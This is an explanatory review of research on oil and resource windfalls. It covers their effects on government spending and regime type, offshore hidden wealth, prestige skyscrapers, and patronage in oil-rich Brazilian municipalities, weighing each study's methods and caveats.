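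As predicted, the combination of autocracy and resource dependence was associated with less education spending. There was slight evidence of more spending on social protection, such as pensions and benefits, and no sign of extra military spending. Pensions make people less likely to riot without helping them organise, so this pattern fits the free-resources extension better than it fits a simple contrast between public and private goods. However, an oil economy employs few skilled workers, and a government might invest less in schools for that reason alone.

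Endrikat also compared savings in 139 countries between 1992 and 2010, counting investment in education as saving and subtracting the natural resources each country had used up. Countries more dependent on resources saved less by this measure, and the pattern was stronger among autocracies. The measure includes private saving, so the result does not show that governments wasted the money. It does suggest that a country with an official fund may not be saving much overall. In early 2015, for example, Azerbaijan's oil fund passed about 96 per cent of its revenue straight to the state budget.

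A country's dependence on resources reflects everything else in its economy, so *Oil Bonanza and the Composition of Government Expenditure* (Okada and Samreth, 2019) uses a more accidental source of wealth, the discovery of giant oilfields containing at least 500 million barrels. A government can decide to explore, but it has little control over the year in which a company strikes oil. The paper compares each country's spending before and after a discovery, using data on 148 countries from 1972 to 2008.

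Total spending rose relative to GDP, but only after several years, as expected given that fields take time to develop. The estimates imply that four years after a discovery, spending was about 9 per cent higher in the most autocratic countries and almost unchanged in the most democratic. In an autocracy that had spent 25 per cent of GDP, spending would rise to about 27 per cent.

Defence spending rose more. The estimates imply that six years after a discovery it had increased by about 23 per cent in the most autocratic countries and 3 per cent in the most democratic. Spending also rose on general public services, a broad category covering the machinery of government, foreign aid and interest on debt, so this increase may or may not reflect more jobs for officials. Spending on policing and economic development fell. Spending on health, education and social protection did not change significantly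 on average.

Behind the average, some estimates show health and education spending rising in the more autocratic countries and falling in the more democratic ones. Petrol subsidies also grew in the long run. They reach the general population, though people with cars gain most. Many of these subsidies never appear in a budget, so a government could share much of its oil wealth without any increase in recorded social spending.

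Some of these findings may be due to chance. Seven categories of spending, six time horizons and two measures of discovery give 84 estimates, not counting those for differences between regimes. Even if discoveries had no effect, about eight of the 84 would pass Okada and Samreth's loosest significance test. The defence result is more credible than most because it appears at several horizons and matches earlier work by Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, who found that oil discoveries raised military spending in non-democracies.

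### Why the results conflict

| Study | Source of money | Form of spending studied | Finding for autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison | All spending not covered by taxes | Social spending | An increase |
| Endrikat | Resource rents as a share of GDP | How governments divide their spending | Less on education, perhaps more on social protection, no change for the military |
| Okada and Samreth | Giant oilfield discoveries | Each category as a share of GDP | More on defence, and in some estimates more on health and education |

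Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use different units. Suppose an autocracy spends 25 per cent of GDP, including 4 per cent of GDP on education. After an oil discovery, total spending rises to 27 per cent of GDP and education spending to 4.1 per cent. A researcher who measures education spending as a share of GDP would report that oil helped schools. One who measures it as a share of the budget would report that oil hurt them, because that share fell from 16 per cent to about 15.

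The studies also make different comparisons. Studies of resource dependence compare countries that have relied on oil for decades with countries that never have, so they may pick up slow changes such as a neglected school system. Studies of discoveries measure what happens in the following ten years. Neither approach captures the effects of a price boom well. When the oil price doubles for eighteen months, a government may give soldiers a bonus without changing the number of teachers.

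Autocracies are more likely to have gaps in their budget data, and standard methods drop any year with a gap. Okada and Samreth assembled data on 148 countries, but their regressions for total spending could use only 107 to 111 of them. Even complete accounts leave out money that rulers send offshore. An average over the remaining autocracies may also combine opposite responses to oil revenue. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, for instance, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a certain kind of threat from below.

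### The problem with GDP

Oil raises GDP, and most of these studies use GDP in their calculations. Suppose oil lifts a poor country's income from $2,000 to $10,000 per person, and its education spending rises from $100 to $300 per person. Education spending has tripled, but its share of GDP has fallen from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

Another country in this example has no oil but the same income of $10,000 per person, and it spends $500 on education. A regression that controls for GDP compares the oil producer with this country, so oil appears to reduce education spending by $200. But the oil producer spends $200 more than it did when it was poor. Both figures are correct. The first comparison shows whether oil income pays for as much schooling as other income does, and the second shows whether children are better off than they would have been without oil.

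The difference matters for the finding that oil discoveries did not raise social spending. Okada and Samreth measure spending as a share of GDP, so their result means social spending roughly kept pace with the economy. If the economy grew by 50%, the government may have spent 50% more on health. They also control for GDP per person, but they measure it in the year of the discovery, before the new field produces anything, so the control does little to bias the estimates for new discoveries. It is a bigger problem for their other measure, which counts discoveries over the previous ten years, because those fields may already have made the country richer.

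Studies of oil and democracy that hold income constant compare Kuwait with countries that became equally rich through industry and trade, and rich countries are usually more democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, describe a correction by the political scientist Michael Herb, who estimated how poor each oil producer would have been without its oil and how democratic a country at that income would usually be. On this comparison, oil did negligible net harm to democracy. Herb's method assumes that higher income promotes democracy even when it comes from oil, which rentier theorists would dispute.

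### Does oil cause autocracy?

Rulers may also affect how much a country depends on oil. Suppose two countries each earn $5 billion a year from it. One has sound courts and a varied economy worth another $95 billion, so oil makes up 5 per cent of its GDP. In the other, corrupt officials have driven out most businesses and the rest of the economy is worth only $5 billion, so oil makes up half its GDP. An analyst might blame the oil for the bad government, even though the bad government came first.

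Haber and Menaldo (2011) think that much of the earlier research erred by comparing countries with one another, which in effect treats Denmark as what Venezuela would have become without oil. Measuring oil per person instead of as a share of GDP does not fully solve the problem, because a weak government that urgently needs cash may search harder for oil and pump it faster. The same objection applies less strongly to studies that use the timing of oil discoveries.

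They therefore assembled long historical records and compared each country with itself before and after it became a major producer. They found that oil and minerals did not generally make countries more autocratic, and in some tests a rise in resource income was followed by a small move towards democracy. They accept that some dictators have used oil to strengthen their rule.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the long records mixed two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over their oil industries and collected far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, they found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after about 1980 but not before. Choosing a dividing line after seeing the data can produce a false pattern, but the nationalisations give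 an independent reason to expect a change at about this time, because they left rulers with much more oil money to spend.

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, also objected that Haber and Menaldo's measure of oil income depends partly on production, which a new government can change. They instead used changes in the world price of each country's main export, a price few countries can influence. They found that price rises made moderately autocratic regimes more autocratic but had no effect on democracies and almost none on the most entrenched autocracies.

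Their explanation is that a windfall makes office more valuable and also pays for keeping it. A secure dictator has already bought most of the protection that money can buy, while a less secure one still has elections to rig and opponents to bribe or jail. In El Salvador, coffee prices had risen by an average of 41 per cent a year for three years before the fraudulent election of 1977. Government forces then attacked protesters, and by the end of the year the country's Polity score had fallen from −1 to −6. The study does not measure budgets, and its definition of spending to keep power includes everything from buying votes to violent repression. Part of the contrast between autocracies may also come from the Polity scale, because a country that already scores −9 can fall by only one more point.

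Studies using other methods tend to find some harm, though not everywhere. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* finds that non-tax revenue made both dictatorships and democracies last longer. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares each producer with an estimate of its path without oil, and finds that democracy was on average 8 per cent lower in countries that had passed through their peak period of discoveries. Gabon was an exception, because political reforms followed its peak. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, finds signs of an oil curse, but they depend on which controls the regressions include.

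*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss but varied considerably by region and institutions. Combining studies reduces the role of chance, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share, such as comparing countries as different as Venezuela and Denmark. The most defensible reading is that oil has helped some autocrats keep or tighten their hold on power, mainly after governments began to collect most of the profit, but has done little to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

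This affects the budget studies too, because many of them hold regime type constant. The oil price doubled over the three years before 2002. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan then introduced strict rules for registering political parties, which cut the number of legal parties from nineteen to eight within a year, and the country's Polity score fell from −4 to −6. A regression that compares Kazakhstan's later budgets only with those of other countries scoring −6 takes the harsher regime as given, although the oil boom may have helped to pay for it.

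## Skyscrapers and offshore accounts as traces of elite spending

Official budgets omit or disguise much elite spending, so some researchers have looked for traces of it elsewhere. Two political scientists in Oslo counted skyscrapers, which are hard to hide. A group of economists based in Scandinavia obtained confidential figures on deposits in secretive banking centres.

### Counting towers

In *Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects*, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2019) argue that leaders often have private reasons to build things their countries do not need. A famous tower flatters the leader, impresses rivals and provides contracts for friends. An elected leader may want one just as much, but has more to fear from voters and journalists who object to the cost.

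To test this, they used the records of the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat to list every building over 150 metres, excluding structures such as factory chimneys and telecommunications towers. This gave them 4,704 skyscrapers built since 1900 in a sample of more than 150 countries, according to their article for the politics website Good Authority. They measured how democratic each country was with V-Dem's ratings.

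Rich, crowded countries have more use for tall buildings, so the study controlled for income, urbanisation and population, and also for income from oil and other natural resources. An earlier version, Gjerlow and Knutsen's *Autocrats and Skyscrapers* (2017), also controlled for how much of the economy the state ran. Country fixed effects removed lasting differences between countries, such as a national fondness for towers, and year fixed effects removed worldwide building booms. With both included, the estimates depend on how skyscraper building changed as each country became more or less democratic. Countries that became more autocratic went on to build more skyscrapers.

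Quartz's *Autocrats are more likely to build giant skyscrapers* reports that, in the 2017 version, a harsh autocracy builds 1.6 more towers a year than a strong democracy. That gap is very large, since 4,704 towers across 150 countries is about 31 each in more than a century, or one every four years. Most countries build none in most years, so a few heavy builders in recent decades probably account for much of the average.

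Democracies built more skyscrapers as they became richer and more urban. Autocracies built about as many in poor, rural countries as in rich, urban ones, which suggests that politics mattered more than demand for office space. This comparison is between countries, so it doesn't show that autocrats put skyscrapers in the countryside, as Quartz concluded. A mostly rural country can still have one crowded capital where land is expensive, so some of these towers may have made commercial sense.

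Gjerløw and Knutsen attribute much of the difference in skyscraper building between autocracies and democracies to democracies' accountability to voters and more open press. Legislatures with more power over the leader did not seem to reduce the number of towers. A free press also helps citizens coordinate against a ruler, so a ruler who censors newspapers to prevent a revolt also makes it easier to waste money.

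### Is a tower a fair measure of waste?

Some skyscrapers are good investments, so the number of towers alone cannot show waste. Gjerløw and Knutsen therefore also measured the distance from the highest occupied floor to the architectural top. The Council calls this "vanity height", a term it coined half-jokingly, according to the economist Barr (2021). The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is 828 metres tall, and the top 244 metres, or 29 per cent, are above its highest occupied floor. When Gjerløw and Knutsen compared similar buildings in different regimes, those in autocracies had more vanity height.

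Vanity height is a better measure of showing off than of wasted money. A bare spire probably costs much less per metre than finished floors, and a flat-roofed tower with no tenants would have almost no vanity height. Private developers in democracies build spires too. More than a third of the height of the Bank of America Tower in New York is above its top occupied floor.

The Shanghai Tower shows how hard it is to judge waste even with good information. RANE's *Skylines a Self Fulfilling Prophecy of Urban Success* (2017) reports that tenants occupied only 20 per cent of its floor space in June 2017, but argues that such buildings still give residents civic pride and help the city attract international business. Shanghai's economy grew from less than a quarter the size of Hong Kong's in 1997 to 50 per cent larger, but the towers may be more a result of that growth than a cause. Gu Jianping,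 who managed the company behind the Shanghai Tower, warned other developers about building too many towers that could stand empty.

It also matters who pays for a skyscraper, because a private developer who loses money on an empty tower has wasted his own money or his bank's. Gjerløw and Knutsen examined a hundred randomly chosen skyscrapers and found that political actors were often involved, more so in autocracies. Involvement can mean full state funding, a subsidy or a new road to the site, so the finding does not show what share of the cost the public paid.

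### How much depends on China and the Gulf

In 2016 China completed 84 of the world's 128 new buildings over 200 metres, according to The Week's *Towering ambition*. Shenzhen alone completed 11, more than the United States and Australia combined. A simple comparison of autocracies with democracies would therefore largely compare China with everywhere else.

Fixed effects reduce this problem because China was an autocracy both before and during its building boom. They do not eliminate it, since even a slight change in China's democracy score could coincide with hundreds of new towers.

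Some evidence also suggests that these skylines are less excessive than they look. In *Exciting, Boring, and Nonexistent Skylines*, Jedwab and Barr use data on nearly all the world's buildings above 55 metres to examine which regions build more than their economic conditions would predict. According to a World Bank summary of their work, East Asia and West Asia (which includes the Gulf) rank lower once the researchers allow for income and population. But most buildings above 55 metres are ordinary flats and offices, so a country could have an unremarkable number of them and still put up a few excessively tall towers.

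The skyscraper study controls for resource income, so it compares regimes with similar amounts of oil money and does not estimate how much of a windfall goes into towers. The share is probably small. The Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, planned as the first building a kilometre high, was expected to cost $1.2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the Saudi government earns from oil in a typical recent year. The kingdom's other giant projects cost far more. The study is good evidence that autocrats find it easier to build for prestige, but it offers little evidence about where most of their money goes.

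### Following oil money to secret accounts

*Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to tracing an actual windfall. Banks report their foreign deposits to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The BIS's confidential figures show, for example, how much money residents of Nigeria hold in Luxembourg, but not which Nigerians own it. The study covers quarterly deposits from 1977 to 2010 in 17 havens that specialise in secrecy, including Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and Singapore. Foreign deposits there grew from about $12 billion to $2.6 trillion over the period.

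Like Caselli and Tesei, Andersen and colleagues used only changes in the world price, which few rulers can influence. They classed a country as petroleum-rich if its oil and gas rents averaged more than 5 per cent of GDP, and as an autocracy if its Polity score was −5 or lower. They compared petroleum-rich autocracies with other autocracies in the same quarter, and made the same comparison among the remaining regimes.

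When the oil price doubled, deposits in offshore havens from petroleum-rich autocracies rose by 22 per cent relative to those from other autocracies. The equivalent rise for more democratic countries was 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

To see how this leads to an estimate of diverted money, take a petroleum-rich autocracy with a GDP of $100 billion. Haven deposits in such countries average about 7 per cent of GDP, so its residents would hold $7 billion. A rise of 22 per cent adds about $1.5 billion. Andersen and colleagues estimate that doubling the oil price also raises GDP by about 10 per cent, or $10 billion here. The share of the gain that reaches secret accounts is therefore

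(22% × 7%) / 10% ≈ 15%.

The 22 per cent figure applies an estimate for small price changes to a doubling in price. Compounding would give about 16 per cent, but it would also lower the estimated rise in GDP, so the final share would hardly change.

The margin of error matters more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 22 per cent estimate runs from about 4 to 40 per cent, which implies a diverted share of 3 to 28 per cent, even if the other two numbers are exactly right.

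The choice of comparison group also matters. In a simpler calculation with no comparison group, a doubling of the oil price was associated with an 8 per cent rise in deposits from petroleum-rich autocracies and a 13 per cent fall in deposits from other autocracies. The fall accounts for more than half of the gap between them. Expensive oil makes importing countries poorer, and their elites may have been drawing on their savings. Using 8 per cent in the formula gives a diverted share of about 6 per cent. But this lower figure does not account for worldwide changes in banking that coincided with changes in the oil price.

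### Whose money is it?

Andersen and colleagues tested whether the deposits could belong to people who had nothing to do with the government. If farmers and traders also send their gains abroad in a good year, a rise in the price of rice or rubber should have the same effect as a rise in the price of oil. The researchers looked at 36 commodities that governments seldom control and found no significant effect on haven deposits in either kind of regime. Among minerals, copper prices had an effect in autocracies, but aluminium prices and minerals as a whole did not. Governments control at least three-quarters of the world's oil production but only about a quarter of its mining, which may explain why oil stands out.

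Deposits also rose when rulers had reason to fear losing office. In petroleum-rich autocracies, they grew by an extra 4 per cent in each of the three quarters before a scheduled election. Deposits from petroleum-poor countries also rose before scheduled elections, so the pattern is not specific to petroleum-rich countries. Before successful coups in petroleum-rich countries, deposits grew by about an extra 8 per cent a quarter, though this estimate uses only 11 coups.

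Other explanations are possible:

- **Oil companies avoiding tax.** A British company that moves profits from Nigeria to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands does not distort the results, because the statistics assign that money to the Cayman Islands. If its Nigerian subsidiary kept spare cash in Jersey, the money would count as Nigerian, but a company has little reason to prefer Jersey to London for this.
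- **Citizens evading tax.** This cannot explain deposits from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, which have no income tax to evade.
- **Rebels selling oil.** The results hardly changed when Andersen and colleagues left out years of violent conflict in oil-producing regions.
- **Too few investments at home.** This would explain money going abroad, but not why it went to havens in particular. Haven deposits rose by 24 per cent more than deposits in centres such as Britain and France.

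The figures include governments' own deposits, so a finance ministry that openly saved its oil revenue in Luxembourg would add to the "hidden" wealth. The comparison with other financial centres also helps with this problem, because a ministry that didn't prefer havens would add to deposits in the other centres too.

It is harder to tell from this evidence whether the money went to rulers or to their supporters. Suppose a government spends its oil money on an overpriced motorway and the contractor banks the profit in Geneva. In selectorate theory, that profit is a private good for a supporter, whereas money in the president's account comes from the leader's discretionary share. Both would raise deposits in the same way. The contractor might also have earned the money honestly and want to keep it somewhere safe.

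The effect was clear only in the most extreme autocracies, those with Polity scores of −10 or −9. Saudi Arabia and Qatar both scored −10 throughout the period, and both gave their citizens free health care and schooling. Hidden wealth and mass co-optation can therefore exist in the same country. Ratings of perceived corruption did not predict how much of a country's oil money went to havens, perhaps because theft at the top is too well hidden to affect the country's reputation.

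### Shell companies and leaked records

The bank statistics record only the immediate owner of an account. If a Nigerian official owns a company in Panama that holds money in Switzerland, the money appears in the statistics as Panamanian. On paper, residents of other havens own around a fifth of haven deposits. A few Caribbean territories with a combined population of under 200,000 officially hold about $250 billion.

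Andersen and colleagues excluded deposits held through shell companies from their main estimates and studied them separately. They assumed that people who use shell companies choose the same havens as compatriots who bank in their own names. Petroleum-rich autocracies' share of directly held deposits is more than ten times larger in Swiss banks than in Cayman banks, so they expected the same pattern in deposits held through shell companies. On that assumption, doubling the oil price raised these autocracies' shell-company deposits by about 75 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for deposits in their residents' own names. The 75 per cent figure is very imprecise, but it suggests that the main estimate misses some of the money that elites try hardest to hide.

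Leaked documents can supply the missing names. The Pandora Papers, which journalists began publishing in 2021, came from firms that set up offshore companies and trusts. They linked 35 current and former national leaders to these companies and trusts, including some who led democracies. The absence of an effect in more democratic oil producers therefore does not mean that their politicians keep no money offshore. Owning an offshore company is usually legal, and a leak covers only the clients of the firms involved, so leaks are better evidence of who uses havens than of how much of a windfall ends up there.

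### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is another free resource, though donors can attach conditions and ask for proof of how it was spent. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, applied a similar method to World Bank payments to countries that depend heavily on aid. When the money arrived, these countries' deposits in havens rose sharply, but their deposits in other financial centres did not. The rise implies that about 7.5 per cent of the aid leaked into havens, with more leaking where aid was larger relative to GDP.

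A war or disaster could both bring a country more aid and make rich people move their savings abroad. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for such shocks, and when they used only the variation in aid payments that came from earlier commitments, so a sudden crisis is less likely to explain both the aid and the deposits.

The leakage rate for aid is half the estimate for oil, but this is only weak evidence that donors' checks work. The two studies cover different countries, and the oil estimate is so imprecise that the true rates could be the same. The percentages also measure different things, because the aid figure is a share of money paid out and the oil figure is a share of the rise in GDP.

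### The other 85 per cent

If 15 per cent of an oil windfall goes to secret accounts, the share diverted from the government's part may be higher, because some of the windfall goes to foreign oil companies as profit and some to workers as wages. If the government received three-quarters of the windfall and all the hidden money came from its share, 20 per cent of that share would have been diverted.

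The remainder is not all public spending either. Bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth that havens manage, and most of the rest is in shares and bonds. If those holdings grew in proportion to deposits, the hidden share would be about 60 per cent, although nobody has shown that they do. The deposit figures also leave out money that elites have already spent, such as what Equatorial Guinea's ruling Obiang family paid for foreign mansions and cars. They measure the response in the quarter when the price changes, so they could miss a kickback from a building contract signed two years later. In an interview for the World Bank's *Oil, Politics and Offshore Accounts*, Johannesen said he would not use the results to estimate the total that elites have stolen, because deposits are such a small part of the picture.

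The figure therefore sets no upper limit on what elites take, and it doesn't show how governments use the rest. If a ruler hid 15 per cent of a windfall, the bank statistics would look the same whether he spent the remainder on hospitals or on his bodyguards.

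## Local governments that received sudden oil money

Researchers can learn more about how governments use oil money from local accounts than from bank statistics, because they can check a mayor's reported spending on schools against the number of classrooms. Towns in the same country also share a constitution, a currency and a legal system, so none of these can explain why one town uses its money better than another. The main studies cover Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Norway, where citizens elect their local leaders.

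### How geography picks the winners

A skilful or corrupt mayor may attract more funds, so researchers look for windfalls that some towns receive for reasons unrelated to how well they are governed.

In Brazil, oil companies pay up to 10 per cent of the value of their offshore output in royalties, and part of this goes to the municipalities that "face" an oilfield. The national statistics bureau draws lines from the coast out to sea, and a municipality receives money if a field lies between its lines. Local politicians did not choose the lines and have no control over where the oil is.

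The oil has little other effect on most of these towns, because the rigs are far out at sea and ships supply them from a few ports. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) found that offshore output did not change the number of firms or private jobs in coastal municipalities. Royalty payments to municipalities, however, grew from R$167 million in 1997 to R$4.7 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation. A 1997 law had raised the royalty rate from 5 to 10 per cent, and oil output and prices then rose.

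### What the extra money bought

*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared 31 Brazilian coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. In 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, the two groups had similar schooling, literacy and housing after adjustment for location. By 2000, each extra real of oil output brought a local government about 0.03 reais in revenue.

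The table shows what local governments reported spending from each extra real of this revenue, and how services changed.

| Area of spending | Reported spending per extra real | Change in services |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More rubbish collection, more people in slums, no clear change in electricity, water or sewerage |
| Education | 14 centavos | About three more teachers and two more classrooms per million reais, five years later |
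| Transport | 13 centavos | Slightly fewer paved municipal roads |
| Health | 11 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No clear change |

Total reported spending came to 82 centavos of each extra real, but residents seem to have received services worth much less. Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money" and suspect that mayors used most of it to enrich themselves or win votes.

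The researchers' case is weakest on education. An extra million reais would have added about R$140,000 to reported education spending, and three salaries and two classrooms could account for a good part of that. The gap between spending and results is harder to explain for transport, where reported spending rose by about R$125,000 and the paved network did not grow, although some of the money may have gone on repairs or buses. The gains in teachers and rubbish collection also did not hold up when the researchers studied changes over time instead of levels. The gain in teachers became too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain in rubbish collection became a loss.

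Household income might show benefits that the list of services misses, although it would not include the value of a free clinic. Among the poorest fifth of residents, income rose by about 9 centavos for each extra real of revenue per person, whereas an equal cash payment to everyone would have added a full real. The estimate for the average household was close to zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about one real to a gain of about 90 centavos, so it is unclear whether average income rose or fell.

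Much of the evidence comes from a few places. Excluding the two areas with the most oil per person changed the estimates little but made them far less precise. The evidence of theft is circumstantial. Mayors of the towns that produced the most oil appeared more often in news stories about corruption and faced more federal police investigations, but that may be because rich towns attract more reporters and detectives.

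### Public jobs and re-election

Monteiro and Ferraz followed 157 coastal municipalities from 1997 to 2008. For every R$1,000 of royalties per resident, a municipality employed about seven more people per 1,000 residents. Nearly all of the additional employees lacked tenure, because the law bans towns from using royalties to hire permanent staff. Municipalities spent 19 centavos of each extra real on payroll and another 20 on other contracts for labour and services, which can include free concerts and workers hired through non-profit organisations. The researchers found no significant improvement in the supply of education or health care.

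Seven jobs per 1,000 people are too few to win a majority, even if every employee's family votes for the mayor, but the jobs may also have won votes from other residents. In 2000, the first election after the boom began, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points. Royalties had no clear effect in 2004 or 2008, although hiring continued until about 2006.

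Monteiro and Ferraz think voters did not know at first how much oil money had arrived, so they took the extra jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. As voters learned about the royalties and saw that services had not improved, they stopped rewarding mayors for the hiring. In a 2004 survey in Campos dos Goytacazes, the town with the largest royalties, 66 per cent of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income and 15 per cent overestimated it. Mayors in towns with local media also found it harder to win in 2008.

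The result for 2004 is weak evidence of learning. Most mayors of oil-rich towns had won in 2000 and could not stand again, so the comparison included only 24. A thesis version of *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* reports that royalties still raised the chance of the mayor's party keeping office in 2004 by 16 percentage points. The lack of an effect in 2008, for mayors or parties, fits the learning explanation better.

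The thesis also describes how valuable political office had become in Campos, which received R$1 billion in royalties in 2008. The day before the 2004 election, one party had R$316,000 in cash in its office, and federal troops came to guard the vote. The electoral court suspended both leading candidates. In 2008 the federal police estimated that officials had misappropriated R$240 million.

### Larger budgets and safer theft

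Corruption could increase even if voters knew exactly how much money their town had. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, model a mayor who can spend the budget, τ, on public services or take an amount r for himself. The services that voters receive are

g = θ(τ − r),

where θ is the mayor's competence. Voters see the services and know the budget, but they do not see the theft, so they judge the mayor's competence by what he delivers. If he takes 10 from a budget of 100, services fall by 10 per cent. If he takes 10 from a budget of 200, they fall by only 5 per cent, and the theft does less damage to his reputation. The model also predicts that larger rents will attract weaker candidates, who have fewer good opportunities outside politics. The mayor then faces less able opponents and can steal more without losing.

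To test the model, Brollo and colleagues used a federal transfer whose formula sharply raises the amount when a municipality's population crosses certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be alike. Some towns did not receive the amount the formula prescribed, so the researchers used only the variation in transfers that the formula explained.

They studied 1,202 municipal administrations that the central government had chosen by lottery for audits, and 2,877 elections. A 10 per cent increase in transfers had the following effects:

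| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10 per cent more in transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Administrations with any irregularity | 79% | +4.7 percentage points |
| Administrations with a severe irregularity | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayors who won when they stood again | 59% | +4 points |

Most administrations had some irregularity, but on average irregularities affected only about 5 per cent of the money that auditors examined, and severe ones about 2 per cent. That is far less than the share of oil revenue that Caselli and Michaels think went missing. However, the audits mostly covered projects with earmarked federal funding, which may be harder to steal than royalties. Auditors also might not flag a useless job if it was legal.

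Corruption and public services can both grow after a windfall. The economist Stephan Litschig used the same kind of population thresholds to study transfers in the 1980s and found that larger transfers increased school spending and improved literacy.

### Which towns resisted

*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studied 939 Brazilian municipalities over the four elections from 2000 to 2012. It found that how much oil royalties helped mayors win re-election depended on how much tax the town had collected in 2000, which the paper treats as a measure of the strength of the town's institutions. A one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised re-election rates by about 6.5 percentage points where tax revenue was one standard deviation below average, but royalties had no significant effect where it was one standard deviation above.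 The paper found no decline in the mayors' advantage over the four elections. A decline would be expected if oil money helped mayors because of voters' ignorance, since the advantage should fade as voters learn.

In the low-tax towns, royalties also led to more administrative spending, more municipal jobs and higher turnout. Royalties affected health and education spending in much the same way in both kinds of town, so voters in the low-tax towns were probably not rewarding unusually good services.

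Tax collection is an indirect measure of whether anyone can restrain a mayor. A town that collects more may just be richer, and Bhavnani and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used GDP per person instead of tax collection. They also found the same pattern with a more direct measure, the number of local councils that oversee schools, security and planning. But the council data start in 2005, and oil money could already have affected which towns had such councils by then.

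Neither they nor Monteiro and Ferraz found that royalties reduced the education of mayors' challengers, so this part of Brollo and colleagues' explanation may not apply to oil. Education may also be the wrong trait to measure. *The Effects of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption* (2020) presents a model in which windfalls attract corrupt candidates, who could be well educated.

Bhavnani and colleagues end their study in 2012 because a 2013 law reserved royalties for education and health. Such a rule makes it harder to spend oil money on patronage, but a mayor could still move the ordinary school budget elsewhere.

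### Tax money and windfall money

Local studies can test rentier theory's two claims separately: that unearned income leads to lower taxes, and that untaxed people demand less.

The evidence on taxes is mixed. Brazilian towns with oil royalties did not cut local taxes, and Monteiro and Ferraz found that they collected slightly more. Indonesia gave some districts a share of natural resource revenue in a 1999 reform. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares these districts with bordering ones that received none, and finds that they spent more and that their local taxes were no lower.

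Colombian towns behaved more as rentier theory predicts. Castaneda found that when a change in the law redistributed royalties among municipalities, those that gained royalties collected so much less tax that their total income did not change. Those that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to replace the loss. Collazos-Ortiz and Schakel (2024), in *The impact of administrative efficiency on Colombian municipalities' fiscal effort*, followed 1,078 municipalities from 2006 to 2017 and found that producing towns with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect tax.

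*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) also compares how property tax and oil royalties affect local government in Colombia. It uses updates to the land register, which change property tax bills for reasons unrelated to the mayor's performance. Extra property tax revenue improved local public services, and the overall comparison linked taxation with better government. Martínez suggests that voters may know or care less about revenue they don't pay themselves.

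Factors other than voters' attention could also explain the difference. Property tax is steadier than royalties, so it is better suited to lasting commitments such as teachers' pay. A town with very large royalties may already have paid for its most useful projects.

An experiment can separate people's attitudes to revenue from these practical differences. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) worked with 1,863 citizens during a public awareness campaign in Indonesia. She varied whether they thought of government revenue as taxes or as a windfall, and how much they learned about spending. Her main result, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, was that people were more motivated to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes, but this difference disappeared when they had relevant information about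 spending. Windfalls could then also provoke action against the incumbent.

A later check using Paler's own data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's replication database entry, *Keeping the Public Purse*. This supports her calculations, but it does not show that a new experiment elsewhere would produce the same result.

Taxes may have little effect on people who barely notice paying them. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) varied the source of the local budget but kept its size the same. It was easier to give people a sense of ownership over tax revenue than over mining fees, but low awareness of taxes weakened that sense.

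Norway's oil revenue goes into a national fund, but some municipalities earn a lot from hydropower and spend the money themselves. Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2012), in *Local Natural Resource Curse?*, used rainfall, terrain and the length of steep rivers to isolate differences in hydropower income that councils could not have caused. Municipalities with higher incomes produced public services less efficiently, but hydropower income seemed to reduce efficiency no more than other income did.

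A council can become less efficient and still provide more services. If its income rises by 20 per cent and its services by 12 per cent, residents are better off even though each krone buys less. Some of the drop in efficiency may come from diminishing returns, since a village gains less from its second swimming pool than from its first.

Paler's result suggests one possible reason the findings from Norway and Colombia differ. If Norwegians can easily find out how their councils spend money, they may watch hydropower income as closely as their taxes. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including wealth and the quality of their administrations, so this is only a plausible guess.

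### From mayors to national governments

A simple version of selectorate theory predicts that mayors will provide public goods because they need thousands of votes, yet Brazil's oil-rich towns seem to have received few. Voters can reward good services only if they can judge what the mayor could have afforded, and many in Campos did not know how much money the town had. The national database of municipal spending included Campos in only two years between 1997 and 2008.

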